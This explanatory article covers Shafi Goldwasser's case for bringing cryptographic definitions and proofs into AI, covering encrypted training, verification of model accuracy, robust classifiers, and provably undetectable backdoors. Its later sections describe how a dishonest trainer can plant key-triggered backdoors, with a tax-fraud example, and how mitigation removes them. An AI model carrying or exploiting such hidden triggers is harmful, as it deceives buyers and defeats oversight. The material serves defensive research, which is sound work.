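# Shafi Goldwasser's case that trustworthy AI needs the tools of cryptography

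## The argument and its model in the history of cryptography, 1981 to 2021

Shafi Goldwasser is a computer scientist who helped turn cryptography, the craft of keeping messages secret and authentic, into a branch of mathematics. Since 2018 she has argued that trust in artificial intelligence should have the same basis as trust in encrypted communication. She wants the builders of an AI system to define its task, describe who might attack it, define what would count as trustworthy, and prove that the system meets that definition, rather than rely only on good test results.

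Goldwasser is the Leighton Professor of Mathematics at MIT. She and her long-time collaborator Silvio Micali received the 2012 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. She disclosed this tie to Fortune readers in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). The commercial interest bears mainly on her case about private data, where she recommends the kind of tool the company sells.

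### From art to definitions

In her slides for a 2018 lecture, *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, Goldwasser described cryptography at the 1981 Crypto conference as exciting, informal, and "art rather than a science". Designers proposed schemes and other people looked for weaknesses, but nobody had defined what it would mean for a scheme to be secure.

An early version of "mental poker", a way for two people to play poker at a distance using scrambled numbers as cards, leaked information about the cards. Lipton (2010), in *breaking provably secure systems*, recalled finding that the scrambling preserved whether each number was a quadratic residue, meaning the remainder that some perfect square leaves on division by a fixed modulus. This revealed only one bit per card, but it let the dealer control who got the aces. Lipton wrote to Ron Rivest, one of the designers, who replied with a fix.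 The fix stopped the dealer from controlling the aces, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's hand, enough to win in the long run. The designers had made sure that nobody could unscramble the cards, but a fair game also required hiding partial information about them.

Goldwasser and Micali supplied a better one in 1982. Their requirement was that an eavesdropper should learn nothing at all from an encrypted message that an efficient computation could extract. The formal version uses a notion that Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, a survey from 2002, traced to that work: computational indistinguishability. Let E be the encryption method and k the length of the key. Take any two messages m₀ and m₁ of equal length. The method is secure if, for every efficient algorithm A and every constant c > 0,

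|Pr[A(E(m₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(E(m₁)) = 1]| < 1/kᶜ

once k is large enough. "Efficient" here means that A may toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length. In words, even an eavesdropper who already knows that the message is either "attack" or "retreat" does almost no better than guessing.

Public-key encryption has to be random to hide which of two candidate messages was sent. If "attack" always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext they intercepted. Goldwasser and Micali therefore encrypted each bit at random, using the same property that had leaked information in mental poker, whether a number is a quadratic residue. They encrypted a 0 as a random quadratic residue modulo N, the product of two secret primes, and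 a 1 as a random non-residue that easy tests cannot distinguish from a residue. Someone who knows the primes can tell the two apart, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so without them.

The proof of security is a reduction, an argument that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Here, the problem is to decide whether a given number is a quadratic residue. An adversary who can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 could solve it by treating the number as a ciphertext, because a guess about the hidden bit is then also a guess about whether the number is a quadratic residue.

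Goldwasser argued in the 2002 survey that cryptography needs such proofs more than other applied fields do. An engineer can often answer a theorist by pointing out that a method works in practice. Security can't be observed this way, because a successful eavesdropper leaves the messages looking the same. She wrote that a system without a theorem is "in a sense worthless".

### The recipe and what it assumes

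By the time of the Strachey Lecture that she gave at the University of Oxford in March 2025, Goldwasser could present the method as a cookbook recipe, and she proposed that machine learning adopt it:

1. Define the task, such as encryption or digital signatures. In machine learning she finds this step missing. Researchers discuss "alignment", for example, without a definition, so that anyone who wants to prove something about it must first invent one.
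2. Model the adversary mathematically. An adversary may only listen, or may also alter messages in transit. The model fixes what the adversary can see and do and how much computing it can afford, and leaves its strategy open.
3. Define what a secure solution is. The definition may fall short of everything one would like, and later researchers may replace it with a better one.
4. Construct a solution.
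5. Prove that the solution meets the definition, under an assumption stated in advance.

The last step is conditional because cryptographers never found the unconditional proofs they wanted. Goldwasser recounted in 2002 that in the 1970s they hoped complexity theory would soon prove that certain codes take too long to break. When it did not, they looked for the weakest assumption that a task needs, then proved the scheme secure under that assumption. Secure digital signatures, for example, exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, so the existence of these functions is the weakest assumption that signatures need.

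Goldwasser sorts the assumptions into four kinds and would like to use as few of them as possible. She prefers computational hardness, the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem, such as factoring large integers or finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The second kind is that the parties to a computation do not all collude. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening slides of an MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) express this as a threshold, such as fewer than a third of the participants conspiring. A protocol can sometimes use such a limit to withstand adversaries with unlimited computing power. The third kind is physical, and includes the laws of quantum mechanics, a noisy channel, or a barrier that stops two devices from communicating. The fourth is trusted hardware, such as Nvidia's H100 chip,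 which decrypts data inside a sealed environment, computes on it and encrypts the result. The instructors warned students about bugs and side channels (leaks through such things as power consumption) and advised them not to trust the manufacturers blindly.

Unlike the other kinds of assumption, a hardness assumption leads to a useful result whether or not the scheme based on it is broken. If a scheme is secure as long as factoring is hard, then either it protects its users or someone breaks it, and the reduction turns the break into a fast factoring algorithm, which is valuable to mathematicians. Goldwasser's course slides quote Micali as saying "Either way, science wins," and she calls this the win-win.

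In the second case, however, science gains but the people whose messages the attacker read have lost. The argument also works only if the attacker publishes, which a spy agency would not do, and if the assumption is about something other than the scheme itself. If the assumption amounts to "this scheme is secure", a break refutes it but teaches nothing more. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complained that many published proofs rest on "ornate and bizarre" problems that newcomers would never expect to find there. Goldwasser partly agreed. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, wrote that proofs are only as good as their assumptions and that some recent assumptions were hard to separate from the constructions built on them. They proposed relying on assumptions that are independent of any construction.

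A reduction lets experts study a handful of old problems instead of thousands of separate schemes, and the confidence they gain carries over to every scheme that reduces to those problems. It does not settle how long a key should be, because the definitions concern what happens as keys grow. Goldwasser noted in 2002 that a function can satisfy them while remaining easy to invert at 512 bits.

Sometimes the recipe ends in a proof that no construction can meet the definition. Goldwasser counts this as a result, and her course slides list three responses to it: weaken the definition, weaken the adversary, or look for a new class of assumptions. Modern cryptography began with the second response. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved that perfect secrecy against an adversary with unlimited computing power requires a shared secret as large as the information in all the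 messages it protects. Public-key encryption is impossible against such an adversary. Cryptographers therefore limited the adversary to polynomial time, and nearly everything people now use to protect internet traffic depends on this limit.

### Two fields with opposite interests

Machine learning acquired its own founding definition two years after Goldwasser and Micali's. Leslie Valiant asked in 1984 what it means to learn a rule from examples. Goldwasser's 2018 slides illustrate the question with a small logical formula hidden in a black box, which might decide whether a tumour is malignant or a bank should grant a loan. The learner receives examples (x, c(x)), where c is the hidden rule and the inputs x come from an unknown distribution D. It must produce a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a fresh x drawn from D. The learner succeeds if

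Pr[error > ε] < δ

and if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the input and of the rule. Such a hypothesis is probably (except with probability δ) approximately (up to error ε) correct, hence the name PAC learning.

With this definition, researchers could use cryptography to prove that some rules are unlearnable. Goldwasser's slides cite a result by Michael Kearns and Valiant about RSA, the public-key scheme that encrypts a number x as xᵉ mod N. The examples are encrypted numbers, each labelled with the last bit of the original x. Anyone can make them by choosing x and encrypting it. If an efficient algorithm could learn to predict the label from such examples, an eavesdropper could use it to read the last bit of other people's messages, which is known to be enough to recover the rest. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn this rule, whatever form its hypothesis takes,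 even though anyone with the private key can easily compute the label.

Later work showed that secure pseudorandom functions yield rules that stay unlearnable even when the learner may choose its own inputs. These are keyed functions whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random ones. In 1995 Moni Naor extended the idea from classifying to generating. He showed that if secure digital signatures exist, there are collections of signed messages that nobody can learn to imitate, however many samples they see, because imitating them would require the ability to forge signatures. Goldwasser summed this up as "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML."

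These theorems concern rules built to be unlearnable. They do not show whether tumours or loan defaults follow such rules, and the success of deep learning suggests that many useful rules can be learned.

Learning theory also helped cryptography. In 1993 learning theorists identified a task that seemed too hard to learn, recovering a secret string of bits from equations that are slightly wrong. A later version of this problem, learning with errors, became the basis of homomorphic encryption. In a talk to a workshop on privacy, announced in NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Cryptography*, Goldwasser proposed that cryptography could now help machine learning in return, with tools to keep data private and to check models against their data.

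### The early talks

Goldwasser's 2018 slides are the first full statement of the programme. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had appointed her its Distinguished Lecturer for 2017 but deferred the lecture to its 2018 conference in Santa Barbara, held from 19 to 23 August (IACR, *Crypto 2018*, 2018). Her thesis was as much political as technical. She argued that machine learning was shifting power to whoever held the data and the algorithms, and that cryptographers had spent more than thirty years on methods that could prevent abuse of that power.

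Goldwasser listed eight challenges. Cryptographers were already working on two of them, keeping data and models private and preventing tampering. She presented the other six as neglected: inputs doctored to fool a classifier, the tracing of stolen data and models, fairness, the quality of the randomness used in training, and two technical projects to adapt learning algorithms and cryptographic tools to each other. Her "Holy Grail" for doctored inputs was a model that nobody could fool without solving a cryptographically hard problem, which would apply the same win-win to machine learning. Her best-known later result instead used hardness to hide backdoors in models.

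Over the next three years she took the case to wider audiences, and the list shrank. MITCNC (2019), an MIT alumni club in California, advertised a talk on 26 March that presented safe machine learning as the "next frontier" for cryptography. The next morning Goldwasser (2019), in *AI and cryptography*, addressed the Strata data conference in San Francisco, with Duality among her listed affiliations. That November Goldwasser (2019), in *Safe Machine Learning*, a lecture at Columbia University, introduced a comparison she would reuse. She said that cryptography and machine learning had a "curious history" in which a success for one was often an impossible task for the other, but that their goals had now aligned.

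In *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, a 2020 talk at the MLSys conference, Goldwasser named three problems: keeping training data private, verifying models, and tracing modified models. By the end of that year she had replaced tracing with robustness. On 8 December she gave an invited talk, *Robustness, Verification, Privacy*, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and spoke of "worst-case adversaries" entering the field. In 2021 she reused the MLSys title at the Women in Data Science conference but discussed robustness, verification and privacy, and she still organised the Oxford lecture around those three problems in 2025.

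Privacy, verification and robustness each have a different adversary. For privacy, it is whoever trains the model and so receives people's data. For verification, it is the company that supplies the model and may have cut corners or tampered with it. For robustness, which concerns how a model behaves when its inputs change, the adversary may be a person who crafts the inputs or, in the mildest case, nature, since the world gradually comes to differ from past data.

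### Whether machine learning needs an adversary

Goldwasser told her Oxford audience that machine learning researchers tend, or used to tend, to resist this way of thinking. Encryption is useful only if someone may be listening, but nobody invented image classifiers or language models to defeat an opponent, so the opponent seems like the wrong place to start a theory of machine learning.

Goldwasser replied that AI systems are very attractive targets and will remain so for the foreseeable future, because states and businesses have much to gain from breaking them. She also argued for preparing for the worst case, since some defences against doctored images work only if the attacker sticks to certain alterations, and an attacker who can put a patch on a stop sign has no reason to do so. A guarantee that holds against every strategy possible with a given amount of computing power does not depend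 on predicting which one the attacker will choose.

The reply is convincing about motive. It fits the first two headings and the deliberate attacks under the third better than it fits natural drift, which has no motive behind it. A worst-case guarantee may demand far more than ordinary drift requires. The existence of attackers also does not show that anyone can build a model that withstands all of them without unacceptable trade-offs.

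Goldwasser has since become more explicit about the limits of the analogy. In the February 2026 course slides, she and Vinod Vaikuntanathan told students to "prepare to think differently", because the two fields have different models, goals and adversaries. Cryptography moves from theory to practice, while AI research is optimistic and driven by experiment. Cryptographic schemes mostly use exact arithmetic over finite fields, whereas neural networks compute with approximations to real numbers, where small errors are normal and it matters whether two values are close.

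Vaikuntanathan's 2025 slides, *Cryptography and AI*, give an example of the difficulty. An embedding turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images land near each other. Vaikuntanathan and three colleagues wanted an embedding that compresses its inputs and for which no efficient adversary can find two distant inputs that land close together. The standard assumptions, even those about lattices, did not suffice, so they had to introduce a new one over the real numbers, that nobody can efficiently find certain grid vectors which a random matrix shrinks too much. This assumption comes close to restating what the embedding has to guarantee, which is the kind of entanglement that Goldwasser and Kalai had warned against. Vaikuntanathan listed breaking the assumption as an open problem.

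## Training by others: encrypted data and checked accuracy, 2020 to 2024

Most people who use machine learning use a model that someone else trained. In her lecture at the University of Oxford, Goldwasser described two problems this creates. The company that trains the model needs data, but the patients or hospitals who have it may not want to hand it over, and the law may forbid it. The client who receives the model has no easy way to tell whether it is any good. Goldwasser proposes encryption for the first problem and a kind of proof for the second.

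### Training on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone who has a ciphertext c = Enc(x) compute on it without seeing x. They apply a public procedure, Eval, for a function f and get a new ciphertext c′. The holder of the secret key can then decrypt c′ to get Dec(c′) = f(x). In 2008, Craig Gentry built the first scheme that could do this for any function.

To train a model this way, let x be the pooled records and f the training algorithm:

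1. Several key holders, who may be the hospitals themselves, jointly create a public key. Each keeps one share of the matching secret key, and nobody ever assembles the whole.
2. Each hospital encrypts its records with the public key.
3. The trainer runs the training algorithm on the ciphertexts and obtains an encrypted model.
4. The key holders each apply their share to the encrypted model, and together they recover the model itself.

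The trainer learns nothing about the records beyond what the finished model reveals. This guarantee assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard to solve and that the key holders do not all collude, since together they could decrypt every record.

Goldwasser conceded that the finished model may reveal a great deal. In the extreme case, it could be a list of everyone's data. She set this leak aside as a separate problem. Differential privacy addresses it by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result. A hospital that worries about what a published model reveals needs differential privacy as well as encryption.

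### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. All the arithmetic is modulo some number q, so only remainders on division by q count. Take q = 17 and the secret s = (3, 5). Someone who does not know s receives three equations:

4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 14

9s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 2

5s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 3

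The exact right-hand sides are 13, 3 and 2, so each equation is off by 1. Without the errors, solving any two of the equations with school algebra would give s. Solving the first two as they stand gives (5, 4), which is wrong and misses the third equation by 2.

In this example, an attacker could test all 289 possible secrets against enough equations. But the number of possible secrets grows exponentially with n, the length of the secret. In February 2026 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan told their students that the best known algorithm for LWE took about 2ⁿ steps, even on a quantum computer. A reduction also supports the assumption that LWE is hard, since anyone who could solve random instances of it could also approximate the length of the shortest vector in any lattice, including the hardest ones.

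To encrypt a bit, the sender takes a noisy equation and, if the bit is 1, adds 8 (about half of q) to the right-hand side. In the first equation above, 14 becomes 14 + 8 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Someone who knows s subtracts the exact value, 13, and gets 9 modulo 17. This is closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit is 1. If LWE is hard, the 5 looks random to everyone else.

Adding two such ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their bits (with 1 + 1 counting as 0), which makes it possible to compute on encrypted data. The errors also add up, and multiplication makes them grow much faster. Once the error passes about a quarter of q, decryption gives the wrong bit. Long computations therefore need bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the error in a ciphertext so that the computation can continue.

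### Three medical studies

Most of Goldwasser's examples come from medicine, where researchers need large numbers of patients but privacy rules keep the records apart. The first is a genome-wide association study, which tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants to see which are more common in people with a disease. For *Secure large-scale genome-wide association studies using homomorphic encryption* (2020), Blatt, Gusev and colleagues, including Goldwasser, ran one on the encrypted data of more than 25,000 real people. From this they extrapolated that a study of 100,000 people and 500,000 variants would take 5.6 hours on one server, or 11 minutes on 31 servers.

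In slides with the same title, Gusev (2025) showed that the encrypted and unencrypted test statistics for the leading variants agreed to two decimal places. According to the slides, the 5.6 hours are for a chi-squared test, which needs little more than counts. Logistic regression, which models the probability of disease, would take 234 hours on data of the same size.

The size of the study's speed advantage depends on which figure is used for the rival approach, secure multiparty computation, in which several servers compute on masked data while exchanging messages. Gusev put its time for the same task at 193 hours, about 34 times as long as homomorphic encryption took. A later paper that Gusev and Goldwasser also co-authored put it at about 37 hours, less than seven times as long. Either way, the result refuted a prediction that homomorphic encryption would be thousands of times slower than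 multiparty computation and therefore unusable.

That later paper, Goldwasser's second example, is *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* by Geva, Gusev and colleagues (2023). It considers hospitals that hold different facts about the same patients, such as genetic data at one and treatment outcomes at another. The protocol matches the records without revealing to either hospital which patients they share, then analyses the combined data under encryption.

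The real hospital data, records of 623 people with colorectal cancer, came from a single centre in Tel Aviv. Simple statistics took under half a minute and a survival analysis about three minutes. The researchers estimated that the usual route, in which a statistician anonymises and then analyses the raw data, takes about ten hours. To test collaboration between two data owners, they split published trial data on 1,006 kidney cancer patients to imitate two hospitals. The study therefore shows that the method is fast and accurate enough, but it did not test the method with two actual hospitals working together.

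Geva and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on the kidney cancer data, completing 100 rounds in 500 seconds. They saved time by having the key holders help with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping once without that help takes at least 24 seconds, while a whole round of training with the key holders' help took about five.

By 2024 Goldwasser's third example had added trusted hardware. Several hospitals wanted to train a model on images of pathology slides, which are too large to send around conveniently. They used federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own images and sends only its model's updated weights to a central server, which combines them. Duality Technologies' *Secure Federated Learning for Oncology Research* (2024) describes what appears to be the same project, carried out with the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Two sites contributed 100 slides each, and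 the results were averages over five runs:

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One site alone | 0.91 |
| Two sites, federated | 0.95 |
| All slides in one place | 0.99 |

Federated training recovered half of the accuracy that a single site lost by working alone, on a small set of slides.

The weights need protection because they can reveal the data used to train them. Google Cloud (2025), whose hardware environment the project used, pointed to research that reconstructed training images from such updates. Google Cloud says each site encrypts its weights, and the server decrypts and combines them inside the sealed environment. Both companies' descriptions of the project are marketing material, and neither company mentions homomorphic encryption in them, although Goldwasser listed it among the ingredients of her example. As the companies describe it, the privacy of the weights depends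 on the hardware, whereas the privacy of the data in the two earlier studies depended mainly on LWE.

### How far encryption scales

Goldwasser told her Oxford audience that homomorphic encryption handles linear regression without trouble and that methods exist for logistic regression, but that large language models are out of reach. The year before, she had acknowledged to OpenAI's staff and guests that these methods run into practical limits with large models, according to *On Trust* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the talk.

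One reason is that the schemes suited to machine learning offer only addition and multiplication. Any other function, such as the S-shaped curve in logistic regression, has to be approximated by a polynomial. Geva and colleagues noted that an earlier team had managed with a polynomial of degree 3, but found that they needed at least degree 32 for another large data set. A higher degree means more multiplications, faster-growing errors and more bootstrapping. They also cited an encrypted neural network with 56 layers that took about two hours to classify one small image. That was inference, which uses an already trained model. Training repeats this kind of computation many times.

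The situation had improved by 2026, but not enough to change Goldwasser's conclusion. In their February 2026 slides, she and Vaikuntanathan listed encrypted queries and private fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) as uses of OpenFHE, an open-source library for homomorphic encryption. But they still called fine-tuning large language models in general "a scaling challenge".

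People who want to train larger models privately can instead accept stronger assumptions, and Goldwasser said that trusted hardware had become the main choice. A trusted chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which computation it ran. But it can leak secrets through side channels, including traces that one user's computation leaves behind for the next user.

Encryption also does not show that the trainer did the work properly. Geva and colleagues proved their system secure only against "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. A trainer who departs from the protocol could return a bad model.

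### Checking a model's accuracy

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a company that offers a model for a million dollars and reports 80% accuracy. The buyer can check that figure by trying the model on a few hundred fresh examples. But the buyer cannot easily check whether 80% is the best a model of this kind could do, or whether a competent company would have reached 95%. Training a rival model would answer the question, but the buyer wanted to avoid that work by buying one.

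Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let D be the distribution that labelled examples (x, y) come from, and H the class of models under consideration, such as decision trees of a certain size. Write L(h) for the error of a model h, the probability that h(x) ≠ y, and L(H) for the lowest error that any model in H can achieve. The buyer wants a model with

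L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The class H is PAC verifiable if there are efficient procedures for the buyer (the verifier) and for an honest company (the prover) that meet two conditions for every D and every ε, δ > 0:

- **Completeness.** If the company is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer ends up with a model that satisfies the inequality.
- **Soundness.** Whatever the company does, with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer either rejects or ends up with a model that satisfies the inequality.

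Soundness holds even against a company with unlimited computing power, so unlike encrypted training, it requires no hardness assumption. The buyer does need some trustworthy examples of their own.

The hard part is convincing the buyer that no better model exists. Suppose each model classifies a patient as ill if a blood test reading is above some cut-off. The company reports that 20% of all patients are ill with readings below 40, and that another 20% are healthy with readings above 60. A cut-off below 40 misclassifies everyone in the second group, a cut-off above 60 misclassifies everyone in the first, and a cut-off in between misclassifies both groups. So every cut-off is wrong for at least 20% of patients, which limits accuracy to 80%. The buyer needs only a modest sample of patients to check the two percentages.

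Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to models made of d separate cut-offs. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to d, while checking one takes roughly the square root of d. For a million cut-offs, leaving aside other factors, learning would take a million examples and checking a thousand. In the original result, the checked model's error could be up to twice the best possible, plus ε. Shafer credits his 2023 paper with Saachi Mutreja with removing the factor of two, and with proving that no class can be checked with fewer than roughly the square root of d examples, where d is now a general measure of a class's flexibility. The 2020 paper also constructed a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

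### Checking with cheaper data

A buyer can also save by using a cheaper kind of data. Some learning algorithms need queries, in which the learner chooses an input x and obtains its label. Queries can be expensive because each x may require a new experiment, whereas random examples may already be available.

The main result of this kind concerns functions f that take n bits as input. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities:

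f(x) = Σ w_S · χ_S(x).

Here S is a set of positions in the input, and χ_S(x) is +1 if an even number of the bits in those positions are 1, and −1 otherwise. The weights w_S are the Fourier coefficients of f. There are 2ⁿ possible parities, but many useful functions, including small decision trees, need only a few with large weights.

A learner who can make queries can find the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, but one with only random examples faces a task that includes LWE with q = 2, which researchers widely believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a buyer with only random examples can still check the work of a company that can make queries, as long as all inputs are equally likely.

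In their protocol, the buyer runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and asks the company to look up the labels. Because the company might lie, the buyer arranges the questions so that it already knows the answers to a random subset from the random examples, and the company cannot tell which ones. If the company lies in a tenth of its answers and the buyer can check 50 of them, the lying goes undetected with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. If it lies much less often, the lies barely affect the result. Once the buyer knows which parities matter, random examples are enough to estimate their weights.

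In the original protocol, the number of random examples grows with n, the length of the input. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) removed this dependence in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, so their buyer needs only a constant number of examples to find roughly the largest coefficient. Goldwasser singled out this improvement at Oxford. They also showed that if the honest company may use unlimited computing power, a buyer can check any class of functions on bits with a constant number of labelled examples, so the question is interesting only when the company must be efficient.

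Goldwasser reasonably presented the 2020 paper as a warm-up. In medical records, unlike random strings of bits, some combinations are more likely than others, and none of these results covers a modern neural network. They do show that checking can take fewer resources than learning, even when the best possible accuracy is unknown.

### Proving that the training took place

A company could instead prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. General methods for proving that a computation was correct have existed for decades, and Goldwasser recommended them in her 2024 OpenAI talk as a way to prevent tampering during training. But such a proof does not show the buyer whether the model is good. The 2020 paper points out that the data may be skewed, and that even a program run correctly on sound data can get stuck and produce a poor model. In their 2026 slides, Goldwasser and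 Vaikuntanathan added that a correct run does not guarantee that a model is robust, fair or aligned.

The methods have also been slow. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a cryptographic proof system that needs up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their method needs much less computation. The trainer records a short fingerprint of the model at every step, and a checker replays a few steps chosen at random. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who cheats on 500 steps escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method made training at most 19% slower. However, the fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with disguised software running on the trainer's own machines, an assumption much like trusting a chip.

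Liu and Sharma's certificates can show whether particular data went into a model, which PAC verification cannot do. PAC verification can show that the model is nearly as accurate as possible, but only on average, so a model that misbehaves on a few rare inputs known only to the company that trained it would still pass.

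## Robustness, tampered models and provenance, 2020 to 2025

A model can be accurate when its buyer checks it and still fail later because its inputs change. In 2020 most research on this problem dealt with small perturbations, such as changing a few pixels so that a classifier mislabels an image but people notice no difference. A defence against such changes does not stop an attacker who alters the image in other ways. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) pointed to spammers who got explicit images past automatic filters by crude means, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19.

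### A classifier that may refuse

Goldwasser and her co-authors put no limit on how the new inputs may differ from the old ones. An attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, so a classifier that has to answer every time may always be wrong. They therefore let the classifier refuse to answer, and let it see the whole batch of new inputs, without labels, before it decides which to refuse.

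Suppose patients are healthy if a blood reading lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, everyone between 40 and 60 is healthy, everyone below 30 or above 70 is ill, and nobody falls in the gaps. A classifier might learn the limits 40 and 60, but 30 and 70 fit the data equally well. The algorithm, called Rejectron, searches for rival rules that agree with the classifier on all the training data but disagree with it on many of the new inputs. If many new patients have a reading of 35, it finds such a rival and refuses every input on which the two rules disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small fraction ε of the batch.

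This gives two guarantees. Let n be the number of training examples and also of new inputs, and let d measure how flexible the class of rules is. With high probability, and leaving aside logarithmic factors, each of these is at most about √(d/n):

- the share of new inputs that the classifier answers wrongly
- the share of ordinary inputs, meaning ones like the training data, that it refuses

The limit on errors holds because the true rule also fits the training data. If the classifier were wrong on more than ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival and the search would not have stopped. The limit on refusals holds because the algorithm never refuses a training input, so it rarely refuses similar ones. Both arguments hold without a hardness assumption, even against an attacker who can inspect the classifier and has unlimited computing power.

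This guarantee requires far more data than ordinary learning. In ordinary learning the error shrinks like d/n, so an error of 1% takes roughly 100d examples. Here it takes roughly 10,000d, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. The batch of new inputs has to be just as large, so there can be no guarantee for the first patient who arrives. There is also no fixed limit on how many of the changed inputs the classifier refuses, and it may refuse them all if they have nothing in common with the training data.

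The main theorem also assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right. If even the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and refusals can't in general go below the order of √η, so a best rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs may mean a combined rate of something like 10%. In a small test, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then mixed in capitals. A simpler variant of the algorithm refused mostly the capitals. The researchers warned against using the method where the training data under-represent some group of people, since the refusals could then fall mainly on that group.

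### When the trainer is the attacker

All of this assumes that whoever trained the classifier did so honestly. On 27 December 2022, Goldwasser gave a talk at the Technion in Israel titled *Constructing and deConstructing Trust in ML* (Goldwasser 2022). It still covered privacy, verification and robustness, but the title was new. The word "deconstructing" fits a theorem she had published that year with Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. They proved that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any neural network. The backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret key triggers, and no efficient testing of inputs and outputs will reveal it.

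In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagined a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The company that trained the model could sell tax evaders a small change that would make the model approve their returns, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only the company could work out which change each return needs.

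Under the theorem, an expert might still find the backdoor by examining the network's weights. Goldwasser said at the University of Oxford that she and her co-authors could rule this out only for very restricted models, such as certain networks with one layer. In 2025, Vaikuntanathan still listed as an open question whether classifiers can have backdoors that such an inspection cannot detect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

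At Oxford, Goldwasser advised assuming that models have problems and processing them before use. She and her co-authors compare this mitigation to hand washing, an analogy they credit to Zamir. People wash their hands without knowing whether they carry germs, and washing does no harm if there are none. Mitigation likewise processes a model or its answers so that any tampering loses its effect, whether or not anyone detected it.

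The method comes from the 1980s, and computer scientists call it random self-reducibility. It replaces a question about one particular input with questions about random inputs. Suppose the correct rule is f(x) = 7x modulo 101, for inputs from 0 to 100. The supplied model follows this rule except at x = 20, where the trainer has planted a false answer. The user does not know the number 7, but does know that the rule is linear, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find f(20), the user picks a random r, asks the model about 20 + r and about r, and subtracts:

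f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If r is 50, the model returns 86 for 70 and 47 for 50. The difference, 39, is the right answer for 20, and the user obtained it without querying the model on 20.

The trainer may know which x matters to the user, but cannot predict r. Taken separately, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two questions therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, and a trial fails at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over three independent trials can fail only if at least two of them do, which has a probability of at most

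3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

This limit holds for every x, including the ones the trainer targeted, so a model that was right on average is now almost always right on any given input.

Randomised smoothing, an older defence, also runs the model on several inputs and combines the answers, but those inputs are all close to x. A dishonest trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy. Random self-reducibility spreads the queries over all possible inputs, and the trainer can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

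### What the proofs cover

Many models are accurate enough to sell, and a dishonest trainer can choose whichever is most advantageous. Goldwasser and colleagues defined successful mitigation by comparison with a distribution of clean models, such as those that honest training would produce. The defender fixes this distribution first, independently of the model supplied. Mitigation is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate model the trainer might supply, the result is practically the same as a model drawn from the clean distribution. The result must also be accurate, and mitigation must use fewer resources than training a new model.

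The definition assumes nothing about the trainer's honesty, and the defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on random examples. It does assume something about the true rule, which occurs in nature and which the trainer cannot influence. The researchers proved that mitigation works for three kinds of rule, assuming in each case that all inputs are equally likely.

**Rules with a few large Fourier coefficients** are rules on strings of bits in which every parity has either zero weight or a weight of at least some threshold τ. An accurate model must have nearly the same weights as the true rule, so the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the same list of important parities in any model the trainer could have supplied. The defender uses the supplied model only to get this list, which the trainer could not influence, then estimates the weights from fresh random examples and builds a new model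 from them.

This covers shallow decision trees, including some that researchers believe nobody can learn efficiently from random examples alone. But the theorem requires the supplied model to be very accurate. For trees of depth 7 on 128 bits, it must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million. The model in the researchers' tax example was wrong 10% of the time.

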